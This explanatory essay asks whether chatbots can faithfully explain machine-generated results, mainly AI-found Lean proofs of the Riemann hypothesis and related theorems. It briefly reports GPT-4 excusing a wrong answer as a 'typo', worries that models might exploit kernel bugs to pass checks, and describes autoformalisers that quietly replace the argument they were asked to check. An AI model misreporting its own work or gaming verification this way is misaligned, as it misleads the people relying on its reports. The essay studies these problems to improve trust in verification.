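# Can a chatbot reliably explain machine-generated results to people, and what trust does its explanation require?

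## What is being proposed, and what must an explanation do?

A machine-generated result is a proof, prediction, program or answer that a computer produces in a way people cannot readily follow. A famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with the company's AI model, Claude, and released on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, and no readable paper came with it. Mathematicians turned to AI models to learn how the argument works. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which he produced with Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini.

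The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Number theorists want to know much more than that, and they can't easily get it from the code. People in other fields have the same trouble with machine-generated predictions and programs. A common proposal is to have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, explain the result in plain words. The value of this proposal depends on how often the explanations match what the machine did, and on how much work it takes a person to check.

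Alpöge's code is a formal proof, meaning a proof in a language so strict that a program can check every step. Lean is the most widely used such language, and its checking program is also called Lean. Terence Tao (2024) explains in *Machine assisted proof* that each step of an argument becomes some lines of code, and the code compiles only if the argument is valid. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the steps. Lean's kernel and an independently written one accepted the Riemann proof, so its correctness is not in doubt.

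The same strictness makes formal proofs hard to read. Given three sets A, B and C, a mathematician will use (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) interchangeably. In most formal versions of mathematics these are different objects, and someone has to write extra code to connect them. Obvious steps can therefore take up more room than important ones, and the reader gets little help in finding the main idea.

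### Where the proposal comes from

Tao made an early version of the suggestion in the same 2024 article, writing that language models could provide a "natural language interface" to symbolic software and machine learning systems that many mathematicians lack the skill to operate. The model would mostly turn a mathematician's English description of a task into code. Tao discussed translation in the other direction separately, mentioning experimental projects that turn a formal proof into an interactive text whose steps a reader can expand or collapse. He also wanted each tool to make up for another's weakness, with the proof checker catching the nonsense that language models sometimes write. But the checker can't catch mistakes in a model's explanation, because the explanation is in English rather than Lean.

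*LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024) sets out a research plan for "explaining explanations" of statistical models, such as those that predict house prices. Existing methods, of which SHAP is the best known, calculate how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. The resulting set of numbers is called a feature attribution. People who know about houses but not about machine learning often struggle with these numbers, so Zytek and colleagues gave the numbers to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for short narratives. Other researchers had tried using a language model to explain the predicting model directly. Zytek's group at MIT took a more modest approach, in which an established algorithm produces the explanation and the language model puts it into words.

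Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, applied the idea to those networks. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of what individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2, respond to. Later methods, such as natural language autoencoders, train a language model specifically to describe a network's internal numbers in words.

By 2026 the proposal had become a selling point. In his slides *Lean* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, lists "AI can explain formal proofs in natural language" among the advantages of formal mathematics.

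### What the model has to go on

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces whole answers by repeating this prediction, and nothing in predicting a word requires the finished sentence to be true. Fluent but false text that the model produces without any intent to deceive is called confabulation or, more commonly, hallucination. An explanation can draw on what the model learned in training and on the material it has in front of it as it writes, and that material varies greatly from case to case.

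If a user supplies a short formal proof in full, the model can read every step it should explain. With 17 million lines, the user will in practice supply pieces or let the model search the files, and the explanation can reflect only what the model reads.

Zytek and colleagues' house-price prompt contained far less. Each of its three rows gave a feature of the house, its value, its contribution to the predicted price and the average value for that feature. A second floor of 854 square feet, against an average of 583, had added 12,757.83 to the predicted price. A basement of 856 square feet, against an average of 1,073.6, had taken off 6,157.86. GPT-4 could report from this that the large second floor raised the prediction, but the prompt didn't show why the pricing model responds to second floors as it does. Yet the scoring scheme gave top marks for "context-awareness" to narratives that also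 suggested what might cause a contribution. Those suggestions come from the language model's general knowledge of houses, so they may be sensible but unrelated to how the pricing model works.

Sometimes the model has only its own earlier output to base an explanation on. Tao retells an incident in which GPT-4, asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, answered 120 and then wrote out steps that led to the correct answer, 92. When asked about the discrepancy, it said the 120 was a "typo". Current models seldom get such sums wrong, but the excuse is still instructive because the conversation contained both numbers and no record of the computation behind the 120, and people often write "typo" to explain such a discrepancy.

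A chatbot has the least information to explain a result when it is given only the result itself. If someone tells it only that a bank's program has refused a loan and asks why, it can only list the usual reasons for refusing loans, however specific its reply sounds.

### Assurance, account and understanding

A person who asks for an explanation may want assurance that the result is correct, an account of how the machine produced it, or an understanding they can use elsewhere. These differ even for simple addition. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 2,026 and prints 2,053,351.

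- If an unrelated program prints the same figure, that is good assurance. It reveals neither how the original program worked nor why the total comes out as it does.
- A log showing that the program copied the figure from a stored table is a true account. The table may contain a mistake, and the reader learns nothing about sums.
- Understanding comes from noticing that 1 + 2,026 makes 2,027, that 2 + 2,025 does too, and so on through 1,013 pairs. Someone who sees this can add up any such run of numbers. Until they multiply 1,013 by 2,027 they cannot say whether the printed figure is right, and the pairing has no connection with what the program did.

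Research can move in stages from prediction to a partial account to understanding. Tao describes how Davies, Juhász, Lackenby and Tomasev trained a neural network on nearly two million known knots and a million random ones. It learned to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from about two dozen geometric quantities. The predictions were accurate, but the formula inside the network was opaque. The team then measured how strongly each quantity influenced the output and found that only three had a significant effect, which gave them a partial account. Understanding took longer, because the researchers plotted the signature against the three quantities and guessed at a relationship that further computation refuted. They then proved a modified version. A chatbot given the same three quantities could easily have stopped at the incorrect guess.

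Mathematicians have a level of assurance about the Riemann hypothesis that ordinary papers rarely provide, according to the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki in Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz o dowodzie na hipotezę Riemanna* (2026). But he adds that a deep understanding of the proof's ideas is still missing. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, put it more bluntly: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026).

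The account also lacks detail. Human authors help their readers by describing the insights and false starts behind a proof, but current AI tools are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process" (Tao, 2026, *Mathematics in the age of AI*). On the day of the release, Tao (2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) mentioned as a consolation that Alpöge is available for questions.

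Helping people understand why a theorem holds can conflict with giving an accurate account of how it was proved. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, a tiny fraction of the original's length. A good explanation of the shorter version might better show why the theorem holds, but it would be a worse account of how Alpöge and Claude reached their proof.

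Some philosophers include understanding in the definition of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and find intelligible, and that it must above all give them insight. By that definition, the 17 million lines do not qualify as a proof, though the theorem may still be true. Tao takes a more practical position in the 2026 essay. He calls a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete", even after formal verification, and says that authors who could not give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. A chatbot's explanation helps meet this demand only if some person learns enough from it to give the talk.

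### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly describes what a result is based on or how it was produced. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. GPT-4's "typo" explanation was plausible because people do make typos, but nothing in the conversation made it faithful.

Zytek and colleagues' scoring scheme comes close to measuring the two separately. Soundness, on a scale from 0 to 2, recorded whether a narrative contained errors or misleading statements about the attribution. Fluency recorded whether it sounded as though a person had written it. Across 90 narratives from each model, GPT-4 averaged 1.789 for soundness and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.211. GPT-3.5 scored very slightly higher for fluency, at 0.811 compared with 0.778. The researchers did the scoring themselves, but on these scores a reader who went by how natural the text sounded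 would have had no reason to prefer the more accurate model.

The same group then showed 20 people the best-rated narratives and bar charts of the same attributions. When asked whether they understood from the explanation how the algorithm works, participants gave the narratives an average of 4.44 out of 5 and the charts 4.07. Both formats presented three inputs and their contributions, which is far less than an account of how the algorithm works. Ratings like these measure plausibility. They are useful because an explanation has to be understandable, but they cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

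Explaining a proof faithfully includes stating its gaps. Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein says this openly and identifies what the guide takes from the Lean code. A text that glossed over the thirteen hypotheses would be easier to believe but less faithful.

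### Who explains what

How much a reader has to take on trust depends on the relation between the explainer and what it explains. In both Rubinstein's guide and the house-price narratives, a chatbot explains another program's output. That output exists separately from the explanation, as a Lean file or a table of numbers, so anyone with the skill and time can compare the two. Everyone else has to trust that the chatbot read the relevant parts, described them correctly and added nothing of its own. A table of attributions requires further trust because it summarizes the predicting model, and even an accurate narrative will mislead readers if the table is misleading. In the Riemann case, the Lean files are public, so readers can check a guide against them whichever model helped to write it. Claude's double role as co-discoverer and explainer therefore matters less than it may seem to.

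When a model explains its own answer, the reader has much less to compare, because the explanation is more text from the same source. The reader has to trust both that the model has some access to whatever produced the answer and that it describes this correctly. Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes first, it can influence the answer, which an explanation written afterward cannot do. However, a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it did so in a given case.

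When a model describes internal states, there is again an original to compare the description with. As a neural network processes an input, it computes a vast quantity of intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. But nobody can read activations as they would read a page of Lean, so an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words, can be wrong without any visible mismatch. Researchers have to test its descriptions indirectly, for instance by checking whether a description helps them predict what the network does next. Most users of commercial models have no access to the activations, so they also have to trust the tests.

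## If a proof has been machine-checked, is its written explanation checked too?

No, the kernel checks only the formal proof, not its English explanation. Readers can easily miss this because mathematicians and companies often publish a paper and a Lean file together and describe the result as "checked in Lean". That phrase can refer to several different tests, most of which don't check the English.

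### What a Lean check establishes

Eight days before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard posted a guide to such claims on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard recommends asking four questions about code of this kind, particularly when an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
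2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?

Computers can answer the last three, given enough memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

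The Riemann proof is larger still, at 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all of them compiled without errors on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but their use of it matters little because other people can repeat the runs and compare the output.

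Code that compiles successfully could still prove something other than the intended theorem, for instance if a file quietly redefined a familiar term. To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Two independent tools found that this statement exactly matches the theorem that Alpöge's code proves. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

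A proof can also pass the check because it assumes too much. The Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, another is a version of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians build new objects by treating related existing ones as equal. If someone had added a fourth axiom that assumed the conclusion, it would have appeared in the list of axioms the proof depends on.

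The kernel itself can have faults. Lean's developers repaired one in the summer of 2026, which they describe in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. The kernel failed to check certain parameters in a definition, so a programmer could make it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. The developers had a fix within an hour of the report. However, a repository about the Collatz conjecture in their account had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, so a second checker doesn't always help. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, which made a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem show up as checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version in which Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof.

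For this reason the verifiers did not rely on Lean alone. They exported the raw proof to an inert file of about 62 gigabytes, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere, and ran several independently written kernels on it. Rubinstein ran nanoda on 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors. Two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound. The versions that shipped with Lean could not check the file because they did not support one construction in it, but newer versions accepted it.

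Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs during 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly asked.

Trusting Lean also means trusting its logic, not just its programming. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) addresses mathematicians who grew up with set theory and find Lean's foundation, type theory, unfamiliar. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory, with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who accepts those axioms therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic.

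The shortened proof, at about 76,000 lines, left less for everyone to test. Its five main theorems, the Riemann hypothesis and four others, are stated exactly as in the original. Rubinstein reports that its 794 files compile, that they use the same three axioms, and that six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run. It is hard to think of a long human-written proof that has withstood comparable scrutiny.

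### The step that a person has to do

A kernel can't answer the first of Buzzard's questions, because only a reader can judge whether a formal statement means what mathematicians mean. Buzzard illustrates the danger with a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Buzzard's version, a, b and c are natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, but Lean compiles it because it is properly formed.

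This slip would soon be noticed, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the Lean version covered only those n that are multiples of 4. Fermat had a method that proves this case, and any kernel would accept the proof, even if the file were still named "Fermat's Last Theorem".

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. Mathlib defines it as the claim that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Starting the natural numbers at 0 is correct here, because −2(n + 1) then runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are the "trivial" zeros that the hypothesis leaves aside. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there. A careful reader must also look up how Mathlib defines the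 zeta function. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted these definitions long before November, and Maier reports that members of the community read them by hand again after the release.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in arithmetic progressions, needed to be checked anew because Alpöge's release uses its own wording for them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. In two of the statements, a strict inequality excludes zeros whose real part is 0. Both would be false if "less than" were replaced with "less than or equal".

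Some theorems take far more reading to check. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Buzzard, a reader would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and nobody he has met claims to have carefully checked the ones for the exceptional "sporadic" groups. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable up to a point, because if a definition had accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that let in groups that don't belong would only make the theorem easier to prove.

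A simpler problem is that the code may not state the paper's main theorem at all. Buzzard counts around 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One of the papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI described the files only as Lean code that goes with the papers, but a reader could easily have assumed that the code checked each paper's main theorem.

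Even when the code and the paper match perfectly, people can still disagree about whether the theorem is the one they wanted, and Lean can't settle that dispute. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (September 2026) that the proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar prize only through "a controversial loophole".

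### One theorem, two proofs

Buzzard's four questions are about the theorem. None of them tests whether the reasoning that leads to it, which often takes up a hundred pages or more of a paper, is correct.

This gap matters more now that AI systems write the Lean version. Automatically translating ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language is called autoformalisation. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people roughly 20 work-years, while Anthropic's system generated its 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

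Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may offer no confidence in the written proof. In the usual procedure they describe, the system receives a correct formal statement of the theorem and a written proof. It drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then revises the draft until the checker accepts it. Nothing in this procedure tests whether the Lean proof still follows the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, departing from it can help the system produce a proof that the checker accepts.

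Their simplest example is the claim that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative for such x. Both statements are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but (0 − 1)(0 + 1)² is −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which proves the claim because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1.

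A user gave the faulty proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, and asked it to write this argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. The theorem is true and Lean verified it, but the argument the user wanted checked is still wrong. Someone who saw only the request and that Lean had accepted the proof would conclude that the user's argument was correct.

In a second example, the written proof is correct, but the Lean proof uses a different argument. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers that stays the same when reflected across its main diagonal, and its trace is the sum of the numbers on that diagonal. The theorem is that if A is symmetric, the trace of A² is never negative. The written proof changes to coordinates in which A has nonzero entries only on the diagonal. These entries are the eigenvalues of A, and the trace of A² is the sum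 of their squares. ChatGPT's Lean proof uses the symmetry of A to show that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the original entries, without using eigenvalues.

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1. The written proof adds their squares, 9 + 1 = 10, while the Lean proof uses the sum 1 + 4 + 4 + 1, which is also 10. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know that the theorem holds, and the Lean proof is arguably nicer. But if a student asked a chatbot to explain "the verified proof" and it explained the eigenvalue proof instead, the explanation would be unfaithful, even if every sentence in it were true.

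### The Navier–Stokes paper

Small examples like these could be isolated oddities, so Bastounis and colleagues looked at the paper and Lean code that OpenAI published for its Navier–Stokes theorem. They work through two places where the paper and the code differ.

One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation that undoes a derivative taken in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the size of the output and its first m derivatives in terms of the input and its derivatives. The paper's bound uses derivatives of the input up to order m + 4, but the closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5.

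The discrepancy comes from how each proof adds up an infinite sum. Both break the input into waves of different frequencies. Undoing the derivative can magnify a wave of frequency k by roughly a factor of k, and taking m derivatives magnifies it by a further factor of kᵐ. If the input has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its wave of frequency k has size at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴, which becomes about 1/k³ after both magnifications. In two dimensions the number of waves near frequency k grows in proportion to k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. The Lean proof uses 1/k⁴ where 1/k³ is enough, and this requires one more derivative.

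The paper's count is correct, as readers can confirm by following the sum, but Lean checked only a weaker estimate. That estimate is enough for the main theorem because the functions involved have derivatives of every order.

In the other example, the paper and the Lean code differ by more than bookkeeping. To help show that two solutions must be the same, the paper bounds a quantity involving the fluid's pressure. It relies on a known theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that help to recover a fluid's pressure from its velocity. The Lean code proves a different bound, which also depends on how quickly the difference between the two solutions' velocities varies from place to place. Its proof avoids the known theorem and instead combines an easier fact about Riesz transforms with a standard inequality that uses a function's smoothness to control its size. The Lean bound can't simply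 be converted into the paper's.

ChatGPT reported each of these discrepancies in a little over three minutes. The prompts included the researchers' suspicion of a mistranslation at that exact spot, so this is weak evidence about how well a model would find mismatches unaided. Bastounis and colleagues also traced both arguments by hand, work they call "delicate and highly time consuming".

The Navier–Stokes theorem itself still stands, because Lean verified a complete proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues say so, but make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They conclude that mathematicians should give the written proof the same peer review as any other paper.

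OpenAI has a good defense of its code, but it doesn't help a reader of the paper. OpenAI could fairly say that it never promised a line-by-line translation. Its repository describes the code as formalizations of "the results presented in" its papers, and the code certainly includes the main result. People who translate proofs into Lean by hand also change lemmas when another version is more convenient. But if "the results" means every numbered estimate, the description is inaccurate in at least two places. If it means only the main theorem, the roughly hundred pages of supporting argument have no certificate.

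### How much does the impossibility theorem show?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful autoformalisation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to find a single method that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists.

Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook. Its author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, no such smallest n exists. Then r is undefined, and a faithful translator should decline to translate the remark.

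For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so r is undefined. Bastounis and colleagues show a Lean version that still compiles. It uses a Mathlib function that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore silently sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean verifies an identity about a number that is undefined in the textbook.

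To decide whether r exists, a translator has to find out whether at least one of infinitely many values of n has no solution. Showing that even a particular n has no solution means ruling out infinitely many candidates, and a general method for doing that would solve the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, no program can decide for every polynomial whether such an n exists, even with a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem. They can make the task harder without limit by nesting more conditions of the form "for every" and "there exists".

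The theorem is sound, but it rules out only a program that gives the right answer for every member of an infinite family of sentences. A person can still check a single translation. Deciding the case of x₁ + x₂ − n takes a few seconds, just as programmers routinely establish that a particular program will stop. A translator can also reply that it doesn't know, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that it often must. Or it can add the missing assumption to the Lean statement and ask the author to justify it. Like an AI, a human translator would have no method that works in every case.

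The theorem also has little to do with the mistranslations in the rest of their paper. The cubic, the matrix and the two fluid estimates are all well defined. The fault was in the test for success, which any valid proof could pass. That problem is serious, but people can work on it.

A project at Meta supports the more practical diagnosis. In the spring of 2026, a team there announced that its system, ATLAS, had translated material from 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation, but Lean users who opened the files judged it less favourably. The team had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, while Jack McCarthy, in a forum discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, put the accurate share at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved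 only results that Mathlib already contained.

Meta's team had tested the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems, which missed the errors. People who knew the subject found them by reading. As the files grow to millions of lines, fewer people will have time to read them.

### From Lean back into English

A chatbot that explains a formal proof translates it from a formal language such as Lean into English, which researchers call informalisation. Nothing guarantees that the English version is a valid proof of anything. The reader therefore has even less protection than when a model translates English into Lean, where the checker at least guarantees that the output is a valid proof of the stated theorem.

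Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, developed a method that uses the structure of a formal proof to translate it into natural language. A language model first describes each step in words. It then summarizes these descriptions following the proof's structure, and summarizes the summaries until it has an account of the whole proof. This condenses the routine steps and makes the outline easier to see.

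Hattori and colleagues tested the method on formal proofs written to follow proofs in an undergraduate textbook, and compared the model's English with the textbook's. They also applied it to Lean's existing library, and they describe the output as highly readable and accurate. The textbook comparison is a sound way to test quality, but it is a favorable case. Each formal proof followed one that a person had written for students, so there was a clear outline to recover, and the evaluators had a good original to compare with the output.

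The Riemann proof offers neither advantage. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mismatch Bastounis and colleagues describe can't arise for it, because Alpöge published no written version. He drafted one with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to release it. The mismatch becomes possible as soon as somebody else writes one, as Rubinstein has begun to do.

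The scale alone makes errors likely. Maier reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the release and found no comments explaining what any of them is for. If a model described 99% of them correctly, more than 8,000 descriptions would be wrong. Summarizing the descriptions could hide such an error in a broader statement that sounds right, or repeat it in the outline that most people will read.

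Having a model translate an English explanation back into Lean fails as a test of the explanation. As the cubic example shows, a capable model will repair a faulty argument along the way, and Lean will then accept the repaired version. Translating from Lean into English doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone who compares such a translation with the original paper still has to establish that the new English is faithful to the code and that its reasoning matches the paper's.

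Justin Asher (2026) compared Anthropic's proof with the papers behind it in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* One AI agent matched selected passages with the code, and a second challenged its findings. The code follows the classical strategy. A solution to Fermat's equation would give rise to a certain elliptic curve, the curve would have to be "modular", and that leads to a contradiction.

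But "modular" has a more limited definition in the code than in the standard exposition. The exposition defines it through equivalent geometric properties, such as the existence of a suitable map onto the curve. The Lean definition requires only a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function, whose coefficients agree with certain numbers computed from the curve. Getting from the Lean definition to the geometric one requires a further theorem, which Asher did not find in the code. None of the differences Asher examined established a mathematical error.

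Suppose a chatbot correctly says that the Lean proof shows these curves to be modular. A number theorist will probably think of the geometric properties, since those are in the textbooks, and so believe that Lean checked something it may not have checked. The explanation is plausible and every word in it appears in the code, but to be faithful it would also have to say which definition the code uses.

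A certificate still supports part of an explanation. Every lemma in a checked file is true, so an English sentence that restates a Lean lemma exactly is true too. Someone who explains the matrix example can say with complete confidence that the trace of A² equals the sum of the squares of the entries. The sentence "the proof uses symmetry and never mentions eigenvalues" is about the proof itself, so a person has to compare it with the code. If the chatbot adds that symmetry is the real reason the theorem holds, the person has no line of Lean to check that claim against.

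## Do mathematicians come to understand machine proofs this way?

Some mathematicians do, when the proof is short enough to rebuild. In October 2026 several used chatbots to study OpenAI's new proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, and within weeks they had simpler proofs. The Riemann proof is far longer, and by early December people had an outline and some partial reconstructions.

### The proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist

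Every prime larger than 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Suppose someone marks the primes that end in 1 or 9 with +1 and those that end in 3 or 7 with −1. In the long run the two marks are equally common. This rule is a real Dirichlet character with conductor 5, and there are similar rules with ever larger conductors. Each character has its own L-function, whose zeros reflect how the marks are distributed. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a zero extremely close to 1. If an L-function had one, nearly all primes up to some very large bound would be marked −1 under its character. "What Siegel zeros say is, something crazy happens," the number theorist Andrew Granville says in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI.

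OpenAI's nine-page manuscript of 1 October rules out Landau–Siegel zeros by showing that there is a fixed positive number c such that (1 − β) log q ≥ c for every real character of conductor q and every real zero β between 0 and 1. The argument is terse and gives no value for c. Banks (2026) wrote out every step in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist* and found that c can be 0.003, using other researchers' computations for conductors up to ten billion. With this value of c, if the conductor is 10²⁰, whose natural logarithm is about 46, every such zero lies below 0.99994.

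The main idea is simple. Banks builds a large square table of numbers whose determinant leads to a nonzero whole number, then finds upper and lower limits for that whole number. The upper limit comes from the size of the entries. The lower limit comes from divisibility, because the determinant is divisible by a high power of each prime marked −1, apart from the smallest and largest ones. A nonzero number with many such divisors has to be large, just as a nonzero whole number divisible by 8, 9 and 25 is at least 1,800.

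On a logarithmic scale, the upper limit is about 13/16 of a certain quantity. If nearly all primes were marked −1, the lower limit would be close to that whole quantity and would exceed the upper limit, which is impossible. Primes marked +1 therefore can't be so rare, and the zero can't be so close to 1.

Claude wrote an initial report on OpenAI's manuscript and an expanded draft of the proof for Banks. Banks then went through the draft line by line, rewrote proofs, changed the notation and verified everything. In the paper, Banks claims no originality for the ideas and asks for independent scrutiny.

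### How the simpler proofs came about

Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a reformulation in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model. Tao called it "particularly elegant", while Green wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk then refined Green's version with Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The proof by Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, is three pages long. Barreto says that the aim was to use more elementary classical tools and that this shortened the proof.

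Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the new proofs, told Quanta Magazine, "I generally won't read AI papers directly." Kerr first asks a model to explain the new ideas, then tries to fill in the details alone, and asks it more questions when stuck. Kerr likens this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

This method works because the finished proof doesn't depend on the chatbot's explanation. If the model gets the main idea wrong, Kerr will probably notice when the details don't work out. If they do work out, the proof is valid wherever the idea came from. The reader can still make mistakes, but other mathematicians can find them in the usual way.

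A proof rebuilt like this may also differ from the original. Banks uses linear algebra and convex geometry to show that polynomials of degree about N^(4/3) are enough for a key step, where N sets the size of the table. Kerr (2026), in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, gets the same exponent from lemmas about lattices (regular grids of points). Working through either proof teaches someone why the theorem is true, but not whether a chatbot described OpenAI's manuscript faithfully.

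The new versions are valuable because people can follow and use them. *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (2026), a paper from November, already cites Barreto's manuscript. Nobody needed the new versions to be sure of the theorem, because a stronger result that OpenAI released at about the same time, the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis, already implied it. The Riemann proof that Lean certified in November also implies it, because its theorem about Dirichlet L-functions puts any real zero between 0 and 1 at 1/2.

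A proof can be short without anyone understanding it. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) lists Pescador's version in its references with a note that GPT-6 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 produced both the mathematics and the text. Pescador may understand every line, but readers can't tell that from the proof. Banks and Kerr provide better evidence of understanding because they describe the work they did themselves.

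Landau–Siegel was also a favorable case. The original proof was nine pages long, and its only input from analysis was a classical inequality. Granville and others had spent decades on the problem, so they were well prepared to recognize a new idea. Success stories like these also give little evidence of how often the method fails. Tao warns of severe reporting bias in the evidence about AI in mathematics, since people announce successes but not failures. Mathematicians who asked a chatbot about a proof and were still confused afterward have had little reason to write about it.

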